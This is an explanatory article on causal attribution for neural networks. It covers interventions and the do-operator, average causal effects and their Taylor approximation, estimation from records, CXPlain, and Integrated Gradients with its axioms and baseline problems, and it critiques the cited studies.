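# Measuring the causal effect of features and neurons on a neural network's prediction, and testing the measurements without known true effects

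## Neural networks as systems one can intervene on

Causal attribution methods measure how much a neural network's output would change if one part of its input or one of its internal components had a different value. People use them mostly to explain individual predictions. If a network predicts a disease from a medical scan, an attribution method can mark the region of the scan that led to the prediction, and a doctor can then judge whether that region should have mattered so much. Developers use the same methods to check whether a model relies on features it shouldn't.

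A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Its inputs, called input features, are numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, a code for each word or a patient's age. They go to a first layer of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on until the last layer produces the output, such as the probability that an image contains a cat. A network in which numbers only move forward like this is called a feedforward network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights are then fixed, so the same input always gives the same output.

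Attributing a network's output to its parts means giving each part a score for its contribution. For input features, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, measured relative to a reference input called the baseline. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats attribution as an inherently causal question and bases its method on Judea Pearl's structural causal models.

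### The do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, which computes the variable from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. Suppose someone has pressed the igniter and put meat on the grill. Three variables then matter, each on a scale from 0 to 3: the gas level, the flame and how well done the meat is. The equations are very simple:

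flame = gas level

doneness = flame

With the gas at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose somebody overrides the burner and holds the flame at 1, whatever the gas level. This intervention is written do(flame = 1). It replaces the equation for the flame with the constant 1 and leaves the other equation unchanged. The meat comes out rare, but the gas stays at 3, because changing the flame affects only what depends on it. Intervening therefore differs from observing, since a cook who saw a low flame on an untouched grill would rightly conclude that the gas was low.

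Most systems also need noise terms, which stand for everything the model leaves out. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use a chain in which a background variable Z affects the treatment X that a person receives, and the treatment affects the response Y:

Z = a(N₁)

X = b(Z, N₂)

Y = c(X, N₃)

Here a, b and c can be any functions, and the N's are the noise. The intervention do(X = x₀) replaces the middle equation with X = x₀. Solving the altered model over the whole range of the noise gives the distribution of responses if everyone in the population received treatment x₀. A randomised drug trial does much the same thing physically. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

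A feedforward network already has this form, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove in a few lines. Each neuron is a function of the neurons in the previous layer, so its formula can serve as its structural equation. The input features get their values from outside the network, and noise terms represent whatever produced those values. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the small example H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the intermediate layers, and Y is the output. Such a network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine everything downstream.

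For example, a network could have two inputs, a single neuron h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output y = 10 + 2h. For the input (5, 2), h is 3 and y is 16. The intervention do(h = 0) changes the output to 10 and leaves both inputs as they were. The intervention do(x₁ = 4) lowers h to 2 and y to 14. The same approach works in principle for very large networks. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a language model with 7 billion weights, under the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph". A recurrent network feeds its results back into itself, which would make the graph circular, so researchers unroll it in time and give each step its own copy of the variables. A network that draws random numbers as it runs, such as a diffusion image generator, needs an extra noise variable for each source of randomness.

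These interventions measure how large the effects are, since the causal graph is already known. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on single neurons only reproduces the wiring diagram that the engineers wrote down, whereas experimenters in the real world intervene to test a causal model that nobody knows for certain.

### Effects, baselines and gradients

The main quantities are easiest to see in a linear function of two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂. For the input (2, 5), the output is 6 + 10 = 16.

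The *individual causal effect* is how much the output for one particular input changes when we set one variable to a different value. For the input (2, 5), setting x₁ to 0 changes the output by f(0, 5) − f(2, 5) = 10 − 16 = −6, so the output is 6 higher when x₁ is 2 than when it is 0.

The "instead of 0" matters because the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, as Holland (1986) argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. In attribution, the reference value is called the *baseline*. Against a baseline of 1, the same x₁ = 2 adds only 6 − 3 = 3. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the baseline to represent the absence of the feature, and for image recognition they use a completely black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average input, random draws from the training data and a blurred copy of the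 image. It is often unclear which of these represents absence. For instance, an age of zero means that a patient is a newborn, not that the age is absent.

The *average causal effect* (ACE) is the change in the expected output over a population of inputs. Suppose x₂ averages 4 in the population. Setting x₁ to 2 for every input gives an average output of 6 + 8 = 14, and setting it to 0 gives 8, so the ACE relative to zero is 14 − 8 = 6. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a different baseline, the average output as x₁ sweeps evenly through its possible range. If that range runs from 0 to 2, the baseline is 3 + 8 = 11 and the ACE drops to 3. (Computing such averages for a real network takes more work, which the next section describes.)

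Against a baseline of zero, the individual and average effects were both 6 because the function was linear. In a network where a feature raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it by as much for the other half, every individual effect can be large while the average is zero. An individual effect is the difference between two runs, so it has no statistical error. An average over a large population is estimated from a sample, which usually takes little compute. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, if the number of runs is fixed in advance, 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the mean of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

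The *gradient* is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in a feature. For x₁ it is (f(2 + ε, 5) − f(2, 5)) / ε = 3ε / ε = 3, where ε is the size of the change, and for x₂ it is 2. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the gradient is therefore also an individual causal effect, that of a very small intervention, divided by the intervention's size. The gradient is popular because the software that trains networks computes the gradients for all features in a single backward pass.

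A *saliency map* displays the attribution of every input feature for one prediction, typically as a heat map laid over an image. With only two features, the map is a pair of numbers. For the input (2, 5), the gradient map is (3, 2), which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. Many practitioners prefer to multiply each gradient by the feature's value, as they would with the coefficients of a linear model. That map is (3 × 2, 2 × 5) = (6, 10), which measures how much the output changes when each feature goes from zero to its current value. Even for this simple function, two reasonable maps rank the features in opposite orders.

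The gradient of a nonlinear function can also miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

### A network compared with a patient

In medicine, nobody can measure a treatment's effect on an individual patient. Stef van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient called Joyce, who would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one with a new surgery, so the surgery would shorten her life by three years. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see that she lives four years but never learn how long she would have lived with the surgery. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference, because an observer can see any one unit's response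 to the treatment or to the alternative, but never both. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows the problem as a table with two outcomes for each person, one of which is always a question mark, so at least half the information needed for individual effects is missing before a study begins.

Holland's statistical solution is to estimate a treatment's average effect instead of its effect on one person. Some people get the treatment, others get the alternative, and the difference between the two group averages is the estimate, provided that the assignment is sound. This works well, and randomised trials depend on it. But it leaves Joyce's own three years unknown, and a treatment could have an average effect of zero while saving some patients and killing as many others.

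Holland also described when one could try both options on the same unit. The response must not depend on when the test happens, and the first test must not affect the second. People rarely meet these conditions. Holland remarked that one would hesitate even with a light switch if the lamp had been flickering on its own. A trained feedforward network meets both conditions by construction, since its weights do not change between predictions. As Brady Neal explains in his post *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference*, the problem disappears inside a computer program because one can change the treatment, hold everything else constant (including the random seed) and run the program again.

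McGrath and colleagues describe causal analysis of neural networks as almost the opposite of most real-world causal analysis. The researcher knows the full causal model, including every weight, can read every variable at once and can intervene as often as computing resources permit. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare networks with weather, brains and economies, which are similarly complex but which nobody can measure or manipulate as precisely. They observe that, in one sense, we already have all the low-level causal facts about a network but lack an account of them that a person can follow.

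An input's effect on a network's prediction can differ from the real-world effect of what the input describes. Suppose a network predicts survival from hospital records, and one of its inputs is the type of treatment. If we run the network on Joyce's record with "standard treatment" and again with "surgery", the difference between the two predictions is the exact effect of that field on the prediction, but not the effect of surgery on Joyce. If the hospital had offered surgery mainly to its sickest patients, the network could have learned to predict short survival after surgery even if the operation helped everyone who had it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that they study a feature's influence on the output of the learned function and do not try to recover the causal structure of the data. McGrath and colleagues likewise say they are not suggesting that networks naturally form causal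 models of their training data.

Distinguishing interventions on the network from interventions on what its inputs describe also resolves most of a disagreement in the literature. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute mere associations unless one adds assumptions about how the data arose. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the gradient as a causal effect. Slightly changing an input of a fixed function is an intervention on that function, but not on the patient, the weather or whatever else the input records. Sarpong and Commey's warning still applies to claims about those.

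Researchers can run every intervention on a network exactly, yet they keep saying, with some reason, that the true effects of its features are missing. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or from the side effects of altering the data.

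The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ illustrates the difficulty. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider it at the input (5, 1000), where the output is 5,000. The gradient is 1,000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which suggests that x₁ has more influence, but they argue that x₂ contributes more. Setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so by that measure the two are equal. Running the function shows how the output responds to each change, but these responses don't determine how to divide the 5,000 between x₁ and x₂.

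## Computing the average causal effect of an input feature

Computing an input's average causal effect requires the network's expected output when that input is fixed at a value and the others vary as they do in the population. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a way to compute this in 2019, and several later methods adopt their definition.

They first remove the hidden neurons from the causal model by substituting each neuron's formula into the next layer until the formula for the output contains only the inputs. The earlier example network, with h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and y = 10 + 2h, becomes y = 10 + 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂). This step, called marginalising the hidden neurons, loses no information about how the inputs affect the output, because the hidden neurons have no randomness of their own.

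The effect of setting input xᵢ to the value a is then

ACE(xᵢ = a) = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] − baseline

The baseline, as before, is the average of the first term, taken uniformly over the range of xᵢ. Chattopadhyay and colleagues weight every value equally because, without other information, the person who intervenes is as likely to pick one value as another. A user who knows more can substitute a different distribution or a single reference value.

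If a feature never changes the expected output, its ACE is zero everywhere. Any other feature has a positive ACE at some values and a negative one at others, since the baseline is the average of the curve. An ACE of zero at one value therefore means only that this value gives an average output, and the feature may still be important.

The simplest way to compute the expected output is to take every example in the training data, replace xᵢ with a, run the network and average the results. This assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, so changing xᵢ does not affect the distribution of the other inputs. The inputs may still be correlated through a common cause. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours because they show the same object, but changing one pixel does not change its neighbour.

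Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid this direct average because it takes a pass through the whole training set for every value of a, and because they argue that the estimate would have a high variance with many inputs. The second reason is weak, because the sampling error of an average depends on how much the output varies and on the number of runs, not on the number of inputs. The bound of 738 runs from the previous section applies to a network with any number of inputs.

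### The Taylor approximation

Their alternative replaces the network with a quadratic function around the average input. Let μ be the list of the inputs' means, with the mean of xᵢ replaced by a. Let C be the inputs' covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together, with zeros in the row and column of xᵢ because xᵢ is now fixed. Then

E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C)

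H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the network's function f at μ. The trace, Tr, multiplies each second derivative by the matching covariance and adds the results. The first-derivative terms drop out because the inputs' deviations from their means average to zero.

For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² and x₂ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the average of x₂² is the squared mean plus the variance, or 1.25. The true expected output under do(x₁ = a) is therefore 1.25a. The approximation starts with f(μ) = a · 1² = a and adds half the second derivative with respect to x₂ times the variance, which is ½ × 2a × 0.25 = 0.25a. This also gives 1.25a. The approximation is exact here because the function is quadratic in x₂ once x₁ is fixed.

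For a network with k inputs, the computation takes on the order of k passes for each value of a, whereas the direct average takes n passes for n training examples. This saves time when there are many more examples than inputs. But an image has so many pixels that even k passes are slow, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids the Hessian. They split the covariance matrix into its independent directions of variation, scale each direction by the square root of the variance along it to get a vector vᵣ, and measure the network's curvature in that direction:

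[f(μ + εvᵣ) + f(μ − εvᵣ) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

Here ε is a tiny number (they used 10⁻⁶). Adding up these curvatures gives Tr(H C). They tested this on a network with four hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One computation took 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.04 seconds using the full Hessian, and the two results agreed almost perfectly.

This comparison shows that the shortcut computes the second-order term correctly, but not how close the approximation is to the network's true average output. The shortcut also takes more computation than it appears to. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and can require more than 1,500 evaluations of the network, run in large batches. Direct sampling could use the same number of evaluations, and its error would shrink as samples were added, whereas more computation would not reduce the Taylor formula's error.

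In the last step, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute the expected output at evenly spaced values of a and fit a polynomial to the results. They use Bayesian regression, which also chooses the polynomial's degree and guards against an overly complicated curve. They call the polynomial a *causal regressor*. It gives the expected output for any new value without running the network again, and integrating it gives the baseline. In the example above, the causal regressor is the straight line 1.25a. If x₁ ranges from 0 to 2, the baseline is 1.25, and the ACE rises from −1.25 at x₁ = 0 to 1.25 at x₁ = 2.

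The regression also estimates its own uncertainty, and one can compute more points where the uncertainty is large. However, this estimate only measures how well the polynomial fits the points. If the Taylor formula gives inaccurate points, the curve can fit them perfectly and still be wrong.

### Where the approximation fails

In the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂), x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When x₁ is set to −0.5, the sum is either 0.5 or −1.5, so the output is either 0.5 or 0, and the true expected output is 0.25. The Taylor formula starts from the average input μ, where x₂ is 0, so f(μ) = ReLU(−0.5) = 0. The function is flat there, so the second derivative is also 0, and the approximation gives 0.

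The approximation is also wrong for any x₁ between −1 and 1, where the true value is (1 + x₁)/2 but the approximation gives ReLU(x₁). At x₁ = 0.5, the true value is 0.75 and the approximation is 0.5.

Every network built only from ReLU neurons has this problem, because its function consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. The second derivatives are zero on the pieces and do not exist at the edges. The correction term is therefore zero, and the method just runs the network once on the average input. A smooth final step that turns scores into probabilities adds some curvature, but the method still can't account for how the network behaves beyond the nearest edge.

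Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that they assume smooth activation functions, but the first network in their experiments uses ReLU. The approximation can also be inaccurate for smooth networks if the inputs spread over a region where the function is far from quadratic. A user can check for this with little compute by comparing the approximation with the direct average at a few values of a.

### Recurrent networks

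The method treats an unrolled recurrent network like a feedforward one if the network's outputs do not become later inputs. But a network that predicts the next item in a sequence often takes its own prediction as its next input. Changing one input then changes all the later ones, so the means and covariances in the training data no longer apply.

For this case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues take every training sequence up to the chosen time, set the input there to a, and let the network generate the rest. They compute new means and covariances from these runs and put them into the Taylor formula. This takes n runs for each value of a, as many as computing the average directly. The runs already produce the outputs we want to average, so the Taylor formula seems to add an error here without saving any work.

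To reduce computation, they also use the network's derivatives to estimate how far back an input can be and still noticeably affect the output. For a network that predicts an aeroplane's trajectory from NASA flight data, this was about 20 seconds. On one flight, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time. The method attributed the predicted sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown mainly to the aeroplane's acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds. This matched the flight data recorder report, and a normal flight showed no such pattern. But the report describes what happened to the aeroplane, so the match makes the attributions plausible but doesn't confirm that the network used those inputs.

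### Iris flowers and handwritten digits

In their first experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a ReLU network to identify three species of iris from the length and width of a flower's petals and sepals. The causal regressors showed that small petals favour *Iris setosa*, medium ones *Iris versicolor* and large ones *Iris virginica*. The researchers also trained a decision tree, a simple model that applies a series of thresholds, on the same data. The ACE for each species was strongly positive in the ranges of petal width where the tree predicted that species. The curves for sepal width ran in the opposite direction, which matches the trend in the data.

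This experiment compares the curves with the data and with another model. Their agreement is reassuring, but any accurate classifier would probably show similar trends, and so would a rough approximation of one. A more direct test would compare the curves with the network's own average output, which is quick to compute for a data set of only 150 flowers.

The network in the second experiment draws digits. It is the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. Its inputs are ten switches, one for each digit, and ten continuous numbers for variations in style, and its outputs are pixels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues turned on each switch and computed its ACE on every pixel. The positive effects appeared where the strokes of that digit belong. They then turned on the switch for 8 and varied each style number from −3 to 3. One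 number rotated the digit, another changed its size, and the others had no visible effect.

The decoder suits the method well because the model treats the style numbers as independent, so the assumption about the inputs holds by design. The switches have a known answer because training ties each one to its digit. For the style numbers, which have no known answer, the researchers confirmed the rotation and scaling by looking at images generated by changing the same inputs. They knew the distribution of the inputs and computed all these averages by direct sampling, so the experiment supports the definition of the ACE but does not test the Taylor approximation.

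### Estimating effects from records

In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) object that this method requires access to a network's structure and weights, which users often don't have. They instead estimate the effects from a table of inputs and outputs, much as an epidemiologist would from patient records.

They pick one feature as the "treatment". Its values are usually correlated with those of other features in the records, so comparing high and low values would mix the treatment's effect with the effects of those other features. They therefore weight the records so that the treatment is no longer correlated with the other features. One common way is to estimate how likely each record's treatment value was, given its other features, and give more weight to records where it was unlikely. They then estimate the treatment's effect on the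 output from the weighted records, and set it to zero unless it is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They compare six versions of this procedure, which differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

Khademi and Honavar's first test uses artificial data with twelve features. In half of the examples the first three features are close to 1 and the class is 1, and in the other half they are close to −1 and the class is 0. The other nine are noise. With 1,000 records, all six versions gave significant effects for the first three features, and they concluded that this agreed with the design of the data.

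But the design only determines which features could help a network, not which ones it uses. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had trained a small recurrent network on data of the same kind. When they replaced the third feature with noise in a million test sequences, no prediction changed. Khademi and Honavar write that they used the network from those experiments, but their estimates for the third feature range from 0.54 to 2.26, all highly significant. Even if it was a different network, the records could not have shown which features it used. The three features are almost always all positive or all negative, so an accurate network produces nearly the same records whichever of them it relies on. To tell which it uses, one would have to run it on an input where their signs differ.

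Four of the six versions also found a false positive in the twelfth feature, which is noise. Its estimated effect was −0.19 with a p-value of 0.04, which is significant by the paper's own threshold, although the text reports that only the first three features had effects. One false positive among nine noise features isn't surprising.

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) makes clear that the trouble comes from positivity, the assumption that every value of the treatment is possible in combination with every setting of the other features that occurs. The artificial data come close to violating this assumption, and no choice of weights can supply combinations missing from the records. Estimates from records also normally require that no hidden variable influences both the treatment and the outcome. This always holds for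 a network's output, because the inputs are its only direct causes and all of them are known.

Real data can have the same problem. Khademi and Honavar also studied a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's age, gender and 16 voice measurements. All six versions gave similar estimates for the effect of age, between 15.2 and 16.8. But for a measure of vocal tremor called Jitter:RAP, the estimates ranged from −4,804 to 23,826, and both extremes were statistically significant. In several versions, the estimated effect of a related measure, Jitter:DDP, was similar in size but opposite in sign. This often happens when two inputs are so closely correlated that their separate effects can't be estimated from the data.

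Khademi and Honavar sensibly advise users to trust an effect when the different versions agree on it. But the third artificial feature shows that all six versions can agree just because they use the same incomplete records.

A third experiment, which comes closer to an intervention, compressed MNIST images into ten numbers and estimated how each number affected the digit that a classifier predicted. For the digit 3, two numbers had large effects. Setting either to zero distorted the rebuilt image so that it no longer looked like a 3. This confirms that the two numbers affect the image, but learning how they affect the classifier would require running it on the distorted images.

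Khademi and Honavar say their method suits any model that users can probe with inputs they choose. But those users could more simply overwrite a feature, run the model and average the outputs, which requires no weights of either kind. A graph of this average against the feature's value is a *partial dependence plot*, which Khademi and Honavar trace to a 2001 paper by Jerome Friedman. If the inputs don't cause one another, the ACE is the same curve shifted up or down. Chattopadhyay and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that no other attribution method could give such a global view of a network.

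Estimating from records makes sense when nobody can query the model anymore or its owner refuses access. For example, an auditor might have only a log of decisions made by a system that a bank has since replaced. The log would have to contain every input the system used, and the auditor could draw conclusions only about combinations of inputs that occur in the log.

### Training a second model to predict the effects

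*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) also treats the network as a black box, but intervenes on it by masking one feature at a time, for instance by replacing the feature with zero or its average, and measuring how much the network's error grows. Suppose the error is 0.2 with all the features, 0.8 without feature A and 0.4 without feature B. Masking A adds 0.6 and masking B adds 0.2. Dividing each increase by their sum gives A a share of 0.75 and B 0.25.

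For N training examples with p features, this takes N(p + 1) runs of the network. With 10,000 images divided into 100 regions each, that is just over a million runs. Schwab and Karlen then train a second network to predict the shares from the input alone. It can predict the shares for a new input almost immediately, and requires neither further masking nor the correct answer.

Unlike the ACE, these scores measure how much a feature improves the network's accuracy, not how much it changes the output. Schwab and Karlen use the economist Clive Granger's definition of causation, in which one variable causes another if leaving it out makes the other harder to predict. Masking a feature that pushes the network towards a wrong answer reduces the error, so the feature's share under the formula can be negative even if its effect on the output is large.

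The researchers tested CXPlain on two tasks, in which networks distinguished eights from threes or gorillas from zebras. For 100 images from each task, they masked the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On the digits, CXPlain did about as well as the best competitor, DeepSHAP, a fast gradient-based method. On the animals, it did significantly better than the best competitor, LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The test favoured CXPlain, though, because CXPlain had been trained to predict the effects of masking.

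A second model can also make mistakes. To estimate how large they are, Schwab and Karlen train several copies of it on random resamples of the data and measure how much the copies disagree. They could check these estimates against real effects because they could mask any pixel and observe the result. Even with five copies, the disagreement was significantly correlated with the errors in the ranking of pixels, and it tracked them more closely with more copies, up to 100.

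The second model is unnecessary when the correct answers are available, as they usually are during development. Schwab and Karlen note that one can then use the measured shares directly.

### Later versions of the average causal effect

Opposite effects on different inputs can cancel out in an ordinary ACE. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is never negative, to measure how much a layer's output changes when some features are set to a baseline. The paper then multiplies the divergence by a term described as its sign.

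However, the printed formula takes the absolute value of that term, so effects can no longer cancel out, but the result doesn't show which class a feature favours. Suppose a network gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. One intervention raises the first class to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.1. The divergence is about 0.37 and the absolute change is 0.4 in both cases, so the two opposite effects get the same score.

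Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how much of the variation in a network's output originates with each feature. They count only the variation that a feature adds, not what it inherits from other features, just as a relay runner who receives the baton late is responsible only for any further delay. Their measure is related to Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the simplest such index depends on how much the expected output varies over the feature's usual values. The score is then zero if the causal regressor is flat and high if it is steep.

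Other recent methods allow for inputs that influence one another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) splits the ACE into direct and indirect effects. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses a causal graph of the features to compute attributions for single predictions, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses one to compute attributions for any model with gradients.

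Researchers have also used the ACE to change networks during training. Kancheti and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts body mass index. If its training data include only active runners who eat a lot and are slim, it may learn that eating more lowers a person's weight. An expert can specify that the effect should be positive, or draw its approximate shape. The training procedure then penalises the network when the slope of its learned effect differs from that of the expert's curve. Because the method compares only slopes, it doesn't require a baseline. On twelve data sets, it produced the desired effects without a loss of accuracy.

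*Contrastive ACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for training a classifier to work on images unlike those it was trained on. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. The method lists the ACEs of all the internal features for each image, and trains the network to make these lists similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. The idea is that the reasons for calling something a cow should stay the same when the background changes.

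All these effects concern the network, but sometimes they also reveal causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, show when they do so for features that are either present or absent. They run the model with the feature on and off, leave everything else unchanged and average the difference over the data. They prove that this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, assuming that the data contain every direct cause and no consequence of the outcome, the statistical dependencies in the data match the real causal structure, and the model has learned the probabilities precisely. If a direct cause is missing, the result can mislead. For example, a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales, without weather data, will predict more drownings when somebody raises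 the sales figure.

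## Integrated Gradients and how it compares with average causal effects

Integrated Gradients (IG) is one of the most widely used attribution methods. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to correct the plain gradient's failure where the network's output is flat, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their average causal effects (ACE) with it.

Flat regions are common in classifiers because a probability cannot rise above 1. Suppose a network turns a single feature x into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 6 the probability is 0.998, but the gradient is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by x gives just 0.015. Setting x to 0 would lower the probability to 0.5. The gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1, even though x alone makes the probability high.

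### Averaging gradients along a path

IG starts at a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, changing all the features together. It averages each feature's gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section shows how averaging the gradient along this path helps. Its gradient at x = 2 is zero, but between 0 and 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, the change in the output.

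Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points in this example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average, 0.4, times the input, 2, gives a score of 0.8 instead of the exact 1. With 25 points, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the accuracy by adding up the scores of all the features, because the exact scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

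IG also has a causal meaning, because a gradient is the effect of a tiny intervention divided by the intervention's size. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes IG as the average of these gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the feature's total change. However, the interventions are applied to blends of the baseline and the input. With a black baseline, these blends are darkened copies of the photograph, and the network may never have been trained on such images.

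### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with a list of axioms, meaning properties that any good attribution method should have:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
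- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- *Linearity*: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have the same value and the same baseline, they get the same score.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity in flat regions. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the layers, avoids this problem but violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two networks:

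ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two formulas give the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks, whereas DeepLIFT's scores depend on which formula the network uses.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only *path methods* satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A path method averages gradients as IG does, but can take any route from the baseline to the input. They added that the straight line is the only route that satisfies symmetry.

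*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, where more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. The theorem doesn't apply to a network, whose output can fall as a feature rises. Paths that double back on themselves also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that forbids negative scores when the function never decreases. The claim about symmetry is also false. Lundstrom and colleagues report that Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that other single paths satisfy all the axioms and are easy to construct, though they are less simple than the straight line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later gave further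 sets of axioms that only IG satisfies.

Even then, the choice of axioms is a matter of judgement. Averaging over several paths also satisfies the original axioms. The Shapley value is one such average. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x₁, x₂), whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). IG attributes the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. They concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

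The same function shows that IG can be unstable. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ falls from 1.001 to 0.999, the output barely changes, but all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. Lundstrom and colleagues found that IG can be this sensitive for a common class of functions.

### Choosing the baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets a score of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the network is identifying a blackbird.

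Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough. For example, a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", but attributions measured against it would partly reflect the microscope.

IG's result can depend on which number represents black. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to compensate, so both networks gave the same output for every digit. An all-zero baseline is black for the first network but white for the second, and IG produced different maps for the two. When the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the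 data, the maps were identical. But when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, the pattern appeared in the maps with both baselines.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attribution methods need another axiom, *input invariance*, under which a shift that does not change the predictions must not change the scores. IG would pass their test if the user also added the checkerboard to the baseline, because every term in the formula would then stay the same. The failure therefore comes from the rule for choosing the baseline, not from averaging the gradients.

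*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) collects cases from brain imaging, the earth sciences and other fields in which different baselines led to very different attributions. In some of these cases, the all-zero baseline was unreliable.

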